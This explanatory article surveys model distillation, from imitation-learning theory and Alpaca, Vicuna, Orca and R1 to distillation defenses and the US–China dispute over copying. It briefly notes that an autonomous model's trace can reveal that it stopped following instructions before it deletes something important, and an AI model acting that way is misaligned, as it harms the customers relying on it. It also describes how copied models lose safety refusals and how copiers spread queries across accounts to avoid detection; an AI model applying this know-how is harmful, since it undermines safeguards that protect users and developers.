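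The limit describes the worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which the expected number of mistakes can be calculated exactly. A copier predicts a sequence in which each item depends on the one before, so a slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip happens to correct it. With the same error rate and length, the expected number of mistakes is about 9.4, which is well below the limit of 25 but almost 19 times as many as without compounding.

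A language model generates each token based on the earlier ones, including its own, so its mistakes can compound too. How much they compound depends on the task. A wrong number early in a calculation can spoil everything after it, but an odd adjective in the first line of a letter does little harm to the next.

In the same paper, Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The copier attempts the task, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation the copier reached. The researchers add these corrections to the examples, retrain the copier and repeat the process, so that it learns to recover from its own mistakes. The limit on extra mistakes then becomes roughly *uNε*, where *u* is the most extra mistakes that one wrong step can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs two steps to recover, the limit for the 50-step task is about 1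 instead of 25. If the expert can't recover either, for example because the car has gone off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *N* and the method doesn't help.

Google DeepMind researchers adapted this to language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023). The student writes its own answer, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given at each token. The teacher had about 3 billion weights and the students between 77 million and 800 million. Compared with ordinary distillation, the students improved 2.1 times as much at summarizing, 1.7 times as much at translation and 1.9 times as much at arithmetic. But the method needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which outsiders seldom get. They could ask the teacher to correct or grade the student's attempts, but the best-known imitators of early 2023 trained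 on a fixed collection of answers instead.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Stanford University's Alpaca, released ten days after the LLaMA leak, started the enthusiasm for cheap copies. According to *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), an academic group on a small budget needs good examples of how to follow instructions and a strong base model that has already learned from a large amount of text. The team used LLaMA, which Meta had released to researchers, as the base model. They then gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT, 175 instructions and answers written by people and had it generate 52,000 examples in the same style for less than $500.

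They trained the version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights on these examples. Training took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. Five team members then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

The result surprised the team, but with 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also consisted mostly of everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts. The team acknowledged that the test was limited and reported that Alpaca made up facts more often than OpenAI's model. In one example, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

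OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Partly for that reason, the Stanford team allowed only academic use of Alpaca. They soon took down the public demonstration because of its cost and inadequate filters, but by then they had published the training data and the method. They recognized that publishing them would show other people, including malicious ones, what was possible, much as the news of GPT-3 had.

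At the end of March, researchers from Berkeley and other universities released Vicuna. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they downloaded about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, and trained the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA on them for about $300. They got no training examples by querying OpenAI's models themselves. OpenAI could have closed the account of a customer who was collecting answers, but that would not have affected conversations that other customers had already made public.

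To evaluate Vicuna, the group used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as the judge. GPT-4 scored each answer to 80 questions on a scale of 10, giving Vicuna a total of 638 to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. The announcement's title rounded this to 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk pointing to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The scoring was also generous even to poor chatbots. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, plain LLaMA, which had no training in conversation and often failed to follow instructions, scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or 74%. The group said that Vicuna was bad at reasoning and mathematics, and that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers on mathematics or code.

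Many people nevertheless concluded that the large companies would soon lose their advantage. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* reported that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saw Alpaca's low price as a threat to companies like OpenAI. In May, a Google employee's leaked memo, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", made a similar argument.

The low prices did not include the cost of training the base model. Training Alpaca took 24 processor-hours, but Meta had used about 82,000 to train the version of LLaMA it was built on. At the hourly rate the Stanford team paid, that training would have cost up to about $340,000. An imitator could avoid this expense only because Meta had already paid it, and started with only the knowledge LLaMA already contained.

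### What the raters missed

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the imitators had caught up with ChatGPT. They trained copies of ChatGPT from three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They varied the amount of ChatGPT's text used in training from 300,000 to 150 million tokens. Most of it came from about 50,000 conversations on ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots in online chat groups.

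At first the copies seemed excellent. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

The researchers then gave the models tests with definite answers, covering factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming. Training on the broad mixture of conversations did not improve the score on any of these tests, and sometimes lowered it. Adding more conversations didn't improve scores either, but using a larger base model did.

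They also tried imitating ChatGPT at a single task. Natural Questions is a test of facts that people can find in Wikipedia. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers of that kind and trained new copies on them. The scores on the test were:

| Base model | Before imitation | After broad conversations | After 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
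| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, 11 points above the larger LLaMA. Training on the targeted questions narrowed that gap by 7 points, while the much bigger collection of conversations widened it.

The crowd workers had been responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the copy with the most training did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The proportion of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, ChatGPT and the copy both answered a question about two methods of reinforcement learning with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong, but a crowd worker without training in the subject would have had trouble telling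 them apart.

The copies also learned to decline some of the sorts of request that ChatGPT declined, so they produced less abusive text as their training went on. This benefit came from copying ChatGPT's refusals along with its other answers. Someone who wanted a model without those refusals could leave them out of the training data.

Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that a little further training mainly changes how it uses that knowledge. LLaMA's original training used about a trillion tokens, over 6,000 times as many as the largest collection of ChatGPT's text in the experiment. The researchers also warned that a model trained to copy a more knowledgeable one may learn to guess confidently when it doesn't know the facts behind an answer. They concluded that imitators would need either an enormous and varied collection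 of answers or a better base model, and recommended improving the base model.

Their evidence is good for the kind of imitation people were attempting in early 2023. It covers small models, simple ways of collecting answers and training only on fixed text. The researchers pointed out that an imitator might do better by choosing its questions more cleverly or by using ChatGPT to grade the imitating model's own attempts. They also couldn't rule out that ChatGPT had seen some test questions in training, which would make the gap look larger than it was.

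The title is more pessimistic than the results. Copying everything ChatGPT could do was impractical, but copying one ability worked fairly well with just 6,000 examples. That matters for dangerous capabilities, because someone who wants a model for one harmful task doesn't need the rest. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*. They consider copying for a particular task the more serious threat to companies that sell access, because copiers can use all their queries on one valuable ability. The Berkeley group also thought that if two developers had equally good base models, either could easily reproduce the other's style and behavior. By their account, a company's protection therefore depended on how far its base model was ahead of those available to everyone else.

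### Orca and longer explanations

In June 2023, a month after the Berkeley paper, researchers at Microsoft described a model called Orca. They agreed that the earlier copies had learned ChatGPT's style and not its reasoning, but they thought better training data could teach the reasoning too. The earlier copies had trained mostly on short answers to simple requests. The Microsoft team prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4 for fuller explanations, for instance by asking them to work through a problem step by step and justify the answer. They trained a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights on about 5 million of these responses from ChatGPT, and then on about 1 million from GPT-4.

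On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, Orca scored about the same as ChatGPT and more than twice as high as Vicuna, which had the same number of weights. On questions from university entrance and professional exams, Orca came within a few points of ChatGPT but was well behind GPT-4.

An explanation gives a student more to learn from than a bare answer. If a problem's answer is 12, many wrong methods also give 12, so a student that sees only the number can't tell which method the teacher used. A worked solution shows the intermediate steps, and the student can practise predicting each one. Libon and colleagues make this point about the reasoning traces of later models, from which a student can learn how to break a problem into parts.

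Orca does not show how much of the improvement came from the explanations, because the team changed other things as well. They used millions of examples, compared with fewer than 90,000 in the Berkeley group's broad collection, and took their questions from a large public set of varied tasks. The Berkeley group had said an imitator would need more examples and wider coverage. Orca's best results were also in reasoning, where a student model can learn a method and apply it to new problems, whereas learning one fact does not help it with unrelated facts.

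At the end of 2023, these experiments suggested that a small model could copy ChatGPT's manner cheaply and, with enough explanations to learn from, some of its reasoning, but that matching the best closed models would take a much stronger base model. Companies that could afford the largest training runs therefore seemed fairly safe from imitation. That conclusion depended on freely available base models remaining weak and teacher models' explanations remaining short. Both had changed by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

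## Training on reasoning traces and efforts to prevent it, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often at great length. It may try one approach, check the result, find a mistake and start again. This text, called the reasoning trace, shows far more of how a model reaches an answer than the explanations Orca learned from. OpenAI let users see only a summary of o1's traces.

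Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which solved competition mathematics problems about as well as o1. Anyone could download R1's weights and read its reasoning traces in full. DeepSeek had also trained several much smaller models on R1's output, and their scores contradicted the belief that imitation copies only a model's style.

### R1 and its students

R1's own ability came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and its developers adjust the weights toward the attempts that score well. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started with a base model of 671 billion weights and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt with reward *r*ᵢ then received an "advantage" of

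*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If one of 16 attempts is right and scores 1 while the other 15 score 0, the right attempt has an advantage of nearly 4 and each wrong one has about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from that question.

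DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, using only this method. Its score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked solutions to copy. R1 had some further training and scored 79.8%.

DeepSeek then collected about 800,000 examples from R1 and used them to train open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. These students, which had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, learned only to predict R1's text and had no reinforcement learning of their own. For comparison, DeepSeek gave the Qwen base model with 32 billion weights more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of these models solved, and includes OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a good model from 2024 that did not write long traces.

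| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32 billion weights, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the distilled model with 32 billion weights solved about 22 on an average attempt, and the version trained only with reinforcement learning solved about 14. An authoritative tone, which impressed crowd workers in the 2023 Berkeley study, does not raise a model's score on this test.

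The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on science and programming. A trace can teach a small model to work through algebra and check each step, but it can't supply much of the chemistry or biology that the model never learned. This fits the Berkeley group's view of where a model's knowledge comes from. Base models had improved, however. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, about 18 times as many as Meta had used for the smaller LLaMA models. R1's students therefore had a strong base model and reasoning traces from their teacher, both of which the earlier copies lacked.

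DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation was the cheaper way to make a small model good at reasoning. Their early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights had failed because the models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer. But they thought that surpassing the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

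### How much text a student needs

Around the same time, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student model could learn from far fewer than 800,000 examples. The researchers gathered 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, then picked 1,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety. Training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on those 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its AIME score rose from 8 of the 30 problems to 15, and to 17 when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped.

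With 1,000 examples chosen at random instead, the model solved only 11 problems, and with all 59,000 it solved 16. A difference of one problem means nothing on such a short test, but the gap between 11 and the 15 solved with the selected examples suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than their number. The Qwen model had probably already learned the mathematics and needed only examples of how to use it over several pages of working. More text from a better teacher model also helped, since a model of the same size trained on R1's output solved about 22.

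Copying a broader range of abilities takes much more text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how a student model's performance depends on the teacher, the student and the amount of data. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, using up to 512 billion tokens. They trained the students to match the teacher's full token probabilities, then measured how well the students predicted ordinary text.

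A student improved as it got larger and as it was trained on more tokens, with diminishing returns from both. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on how well the teacher predicted text. A better teacher produced a better student up to a point, after which the student got worse because it was too limited to imitate a teacher so far ahead of it. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and it means the strongest teacher is not always the best choice for training a small model.

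Distillation saved compute compared with training the student directly on ordinary text if the teacher already existed or would serve several students. This advantage held up to some level of compute, which was higher for larger students, but ordinary training caught up with enough data and compute. A developer who had to train a teacher just to produce one student usually did better to train the student directly.

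Training a student model takes far less computation if its teacher already exists. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and running a model takes about two. A student with 1 billion weights that learns from 20 billion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train, and running a teacher with 10 billion weights over the same text takes another 4 × 10²⁰. If the developer must first train that teacher on 200 billion tokens, that adds 1.2 × 10²² operations, and the whole project takes about 24 times as much computation. With the same total, the developer could train the student directly on about 100 times as much text.

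Anyone who distills a rival's model always has an advantage, because the rival has already paid to train the teacher. However, the exact scaling laws for distillation may not apply, because outsiders seldom get the teacher's full probabilities, and a model's skill at predicting web text is only loosely related to its skill at solving problems.

### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

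In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning almost always produced more accurate models than distillation when both methods used the same questions, whereas DeepSeek's comparison had strongly favored distillation. They trained models from several families on mathematics problems, either by reinforcement learning or by distillation from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The one exception was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

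They explain this with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If the model solves a particular problem with probability *p* each time, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and pass@1 is simply its accuracy. On AIME, R1 has a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0%, so there are some problems that it can solve but usually doesn't.

On a hypothetical test of two problems, a model might solve the first 90% of the time and the second never after reinforcement learning, but the first 60% of the time and the second 10% after distillation. The model trained with reinforcement learning has the higher average accuracy, at 45% against 35%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, it solves only the first, while the distilled model almost certainly solves both.

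Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@*k* more at high values of *k*. The difference arises because distillation minimizes cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes a student for assigning almost no probability to something its teacher writes. The student therefore spreads its probability over many approaches, including some it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning instead concentrates probability on approaches that already work.

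This also explains why distillation followed by reinforcement learning works well. A model that never solves a problem can't learn from it through reinforcement learning. If distillation raises the model's chance of success to 10% per attempt, at least one of DeepSeek's 16 attempts per question will succeed about 81% of the time, and reinforcement learning can then make that success more common.

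The two teams' results are compatible because their teachers differed. R1 had about 20 times as many weights as the 32-billion-weight student and could demonstrate many solutions that the student would not have found alone. The teacher in the later experiments was much closer to its students, so they had less to learn from it. DeepSeek also did not hold the questions constant, and its students may have gained from the wider range of examples. The teams did not disagree about the best procedure, because DeepSeek's researchers expected reinforcement learning to improve their distilled models substantially and left that work to others.

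The combination makes copying hard to prevent, because stolen traces only have to help the student solve some problems that it could never solve before. The copier's own training can then turn the student into a good model. Javaheri and colleagues could test this only on small models and in mathematics, but several developers of larger models describe the same sequence in their own training.

### Skill without the safety training

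A student model can acquire a teacher model's skills without its cautious behavior. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this as a reason to worry about unauthorized copies, apart from the commercial loss.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to imitate Meditron-7B, an open medical model. They used 25,000 of Meditron's answers to harmless medical questions, and the process cost about $12. The trained model's answers to ordinary questions were similar to Meditron's. It gave unsafe answers to 86% of 50 requests for dangerous or unethical help, on subjects such as self-harm and drug misuse, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the Llama model before this training.

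The student was thus less safe than both its teacher and the model it started from. Its training data contained thousands of helpful answers and no refusals, whereas the data for the Berkeley copies of ChatGPT also included refusals.

The test used 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points and the exact figures are uncertain. Meditron was also a poor example of a safe model, because it answered two-thirds of the dangerous requests itself. Still, the gap between 46% and 86% is too large to be due to chance, and it appeared even though no one tried to remove the student's safety training.

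### Watching accounts, withholding text and marking it

A company that sells access to a closed model can try to stop copiers by limiting how many questions each customer may send, looking for customers whose questions cover a subject too systematically, and closing their accounts. But a copier can spread the questions over hundreds of accounts that each look like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that one campaign used varied types of account, which made it harder to recognize as a single operation. Javaheri and colleagues think companies mostly discover such campaigns afterwards. They recommend looking for groups of related questions across accounts as they arrive, but admit that nobody has an easy way to do this.

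Companies can also withhold part of what the model produces. Many stopped providing full token probabilities, but this gives little protection if the customer still gets the text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much. Their teacher was a small Qwen model that they had trained on school mathematics, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They gave students different kinds of output from it and calculated the share of that improvement each student gained:

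share recovered = (student's score − original score) / (teacher's score − original score)

A student model trained only on the scores of the most likely tokens recovered 12% of the improvement, reaching a test score of about 9%. One trained on the scores of all tokens recovered 56% and scored about 27%, while one trained on worked solutions written by the teacher model recovered 96% and scored about 43%. The first two students received scores only for text that already existed, whereas the third received the teacher's complete solutions to problems. The experiment covered one small model and one skill, but withholding scores while selling the text evidently leaves the more useful training material available.

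Hiding the reasoning trace removes more information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replace the trace with a summary, which still gives users some idea of how the model reached its answer. Javaheri and colleagues found that this too was insufficient to prevent distillation, because student models could gain about as much from summarized traces as from full ones when reinforcement learning followed.

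OpenAI's own experiments gave more support for using summaries to limit distillation. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a test in which the company trained student models on programming and defensive security work. Students trained on the exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. The results may differ because the other team studied mathematics while OpenAI studied longer practical tasks, or because OpenAI's students had less reinforcement learning afterwards. The amount of detail in a summary must matter as well, since a very short one gives a copier less to learn from, though it is also less informative for an honest customer.

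A company can also watermark its model's output by making the model slightly favor certain words, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can find. Diao and colleagues describe earlier research by Sander and others, who found that the pattern survives in a student model trained on watermarked text, even if only a small part of its training text was watermarked. A watermark could therefore help a company prove that a rival had copied its model, if it can examine the rival's output, but only after the rival has gained the capability.

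Finally, a company can alter its model's output to harm any model trained on it. Libon and colleagues mention an example that came to light in March 2026, when the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked. In some sessions, Anthropic's servers secretly added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. A model trained on the resulting text would learn partly from invented material.

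### Poisoned traces

The best-known method of this kind is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The teacher normally picks its next token *y* with probability *p*(*y*). Under the new method, the company also estimates Δ(*y*), the amount by which training on that token would increase a student's errors. It can't see the copier's model, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. The teacher then picks tokens with probabilities proportional to

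*p*(*y*) · exp(*λ*Δ(*y*))

where *λ* sets the strength of the poisoning and a value of zero leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the teacher would choose one word 70% of the time and another 30%, and *λ*Δ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second word's probability rises to 54%. The teacher now usually writes the word that it considered worse, so its own answers suffer along with the student's. Libon and colleagues report that on a test of school mathematics, settings that cost the teacher about 20% of its accuracy cost a student about 40%.

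Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage from poisoned reasoning traces lasts. They used a teacher with 1.5 billion weights and a student with 0.5 billion, and chose three levels of poisoning, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. Immediately after distillation, the poisoned students did worse than a student trained on clean traces, as the method's designers intended. After all of these students received reinforcement learning, those with low and mild poisoning almost caught up with the clean one and did better than a student that had received reinforcement learning but no traces.

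Only the strongest poisoning did lasting harm, but it also cost the teacher model 86% of its accuracy, which would make it useless to paying customers. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a company would accept even a 10% loss, since customers could switch to a competitor. More generally, they argue that a mathematician who asks for every step of a proof sends the same request as a copier who wants training material, so making the answer less useful to the copier also makes it less useful to the mathematician.

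That argument is weaker for subjects where a company is willing to refuse most requests anyway. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards against helping with cyberattacks reportedly also blocked an attempt to copy its cyber skills. Those safeguards leave legitimate security researchers with less help.

### When a defense counts as broken

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can call a distillation defense sound or broken without first saying what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker by the number of requests it can send, the number of different questions it has, and the service features it can use. The first two are separate because good questions are scarce and expensive, while repeating one costs little.

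Most earlier tests assumed an attacker who asked each question once and trained on whatever answer came back. When Libon and colleagues changed only the assumed number of requests, the estimated harm that antidistillation sampling did to a student model fell from about 40% to a few percent in the gentler settings. Neither estimate means much without the number of requests it assumes.

One proposal is to base the attacker's number of requests on what honest customers do. If a defense reduces the teacher's accuracy to 70%, a customer who needs a correct answer has to ask about 1.4 times on average. It makes no sense to assume an attacker would be less persistent. A stronger defense makes honest customers repeat their requests more often, so this rule also allows the attacker more requests.

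They are mainly concerned that a company, court or regulator relying on a defense may not know that its designers tested it only against a very passive attacker, and may stop looking for a better one. The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues support and extend that warning. Libon and colleagues varied how the attacker obtained the text, but evaluated the student models as soon as distillation had finished. A fair test would also have to specify how much training the attacker can do after distillation.

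### New proposals and the measures of late 2026

Diao and colleagues propose a defense that keeps each customer's answers as good as before. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, so it can answer the same question in many ways. Their method derives those numbers from the meaning of the question and from how many times the account has asked something similar. A single customer still gets varied answers, but if 50 accounts each ask similar questions, their answers will resemble one another, and anyone using those accounts to copy the model will get much less variety than they paid for.

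In the simplest version of the method, *K* accounts that each collect *T* answers get only *T* different answers in total, not *KT*. The theoretical limit on the gap between a student's errors in training and on new material therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* instead of the usual 1/√(*KT*), which makes it about seven times as large with 50 accounts. Diao and colleagues tested a more practical version on a Qwen teacher with 397 billion weights and students with 7 billion or 8 billion, and the students became worse at mathematics and programming. The effect depends on how wide a range of questions the copier can ask about its chosen task. The method would also do little to stop someone from gathering a collection as small as the one behind s1, because that doesn't require many accounts.

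Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, propose a more ambitious approach. They would build a model whose skill depends on internal limits that keep its reasoning stable, so that a student model could not easily acquire the skill without the stability. They have not built such a model or explained how the limits would work in practice, so the proposal is still a hypothesis, though one that could be tested.

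On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the amount of data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure refers to Claude's reasoning tokens, of which copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer than before. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, adds that Anthropic had closed tens of thousands of accounts and reported a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

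A reduction of that size makes large-scale copying much slower and more expensive, but it may not stop someone from copying a single skill. If a copier had been collecting 10 million traces, a 99% cut would leave 100,000, 100 times as many as s1 used. The estimate covers only copying that Anthropic can detect, and the new methods do not affect traces that copiers saved earlier.

OpenAI reported similar progress in November. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra in the company's internal tests, and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now checks for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside programs, and it discards protected reasoning when a user edits an earlier message. The tests measure whether someone can obtain the hidden trace, not how much a student model could learn from the answers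 and summaries that OpenAI still provides.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it. When a model works alone on a long task, its trace often shows the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and a customer who can't read the trace may notice only after the model has deleted something important. Developers can still read the traces, so hiding them from customers leaves this kind of oversight to the developers.

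None of these defenses covers open-weight teachers. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1 or one of its successors and collect as many full traces as they like, without an account that a company could close. Hiding a closed model's reasoning therefore protects only the abilities that the best open-weight models don't yet have.

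## The dispute over distillation of American models, 2025 and 2026

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of using distillation to catch up with them cheaply. The accusation began with R1 in January 2025. By late 2026 it had led to a bill in Congress, threats of sanctions and talks between the two governments. Chinese officials defend distillation as normal industry practice. The two sides disagree about whether the Chinese companies did anything illegal and how much of China's progress distillation explains.

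### The first accusations

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. It did not publish that evidence. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, discussed the subject on Fox News the same month, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, in the version of its R1 paper published in the journal Nature. It wrote that it had trained V3, the base model for R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of training. It acknowledged that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI.

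Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's account of its training because the company did not publish its training data. Its denial that it copied o1's reasoning is plausible, however, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning traces and R1-Zero had learned to reason without worked solutions.

The companies made more specific accusations in February 2026. In a memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to access American models and collect their output, according to Just Security. On 23 February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is one request and the model's response.

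MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mainly about programming and using software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so its model can benefit from Claude's judgement without copying Claude's text.

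Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The developers accessed it through resellers known as transfer stations, which run thousands of accounts under false identities and replace any that Anthropic closes. Many ordinary customers use the same resellers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in June 2026 that the top reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Traffic from a reseller therefore does not prove distillation. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because tens of thousands of similar requests, spread over hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

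To work out who was responsible, Anthropic compared network addresses and the technical details attached to each request. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

If Anthropic describes its records accurately, they are good evidence of who collected the answers. But Anthropic has not released them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The Journal reports that American companies such as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase are switching to Chinese models to cut costs. OpenAI has a similar commercial interest. Anthropic also supports controls on chip exports to China, and used the same report to argue that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.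 None of this makes the accusations false, but it is a good reason to want independent confirmation.

### Washington, Chengdu and Kimi K3

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, mostly by organizations in China. The office promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign organizations responsible accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish such organizations.

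The administration did not object to distillation in general. Michael Kratsios, the director of the office that issued the memo, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, gives the only detailed account of the meetings, based on unnamed sources. US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where a company's conduct did amount to such theft, but made no concrete commitment.

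Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month. A senior White House official then accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build it (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). According to the Journal, the administration called Moonshot's methods "covert" but not necessarily illegal. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and told Chinese media that it came from the company's own improvements to the model's architecture (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*).

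Both sides could be partly right, since a developer can improve a model's architecture and also train it on another model's answers. The dates allow for some distillation but limit its role. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, about six weeks before the accusation. In that time Moonshot could have collected answers and used them in the last stages of training, but it must have largely finished the base model already.

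### September's claims

On 8 September, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about their distillation campaigns. They described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

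China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. It called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also complain that the American agencies offered no evidence.

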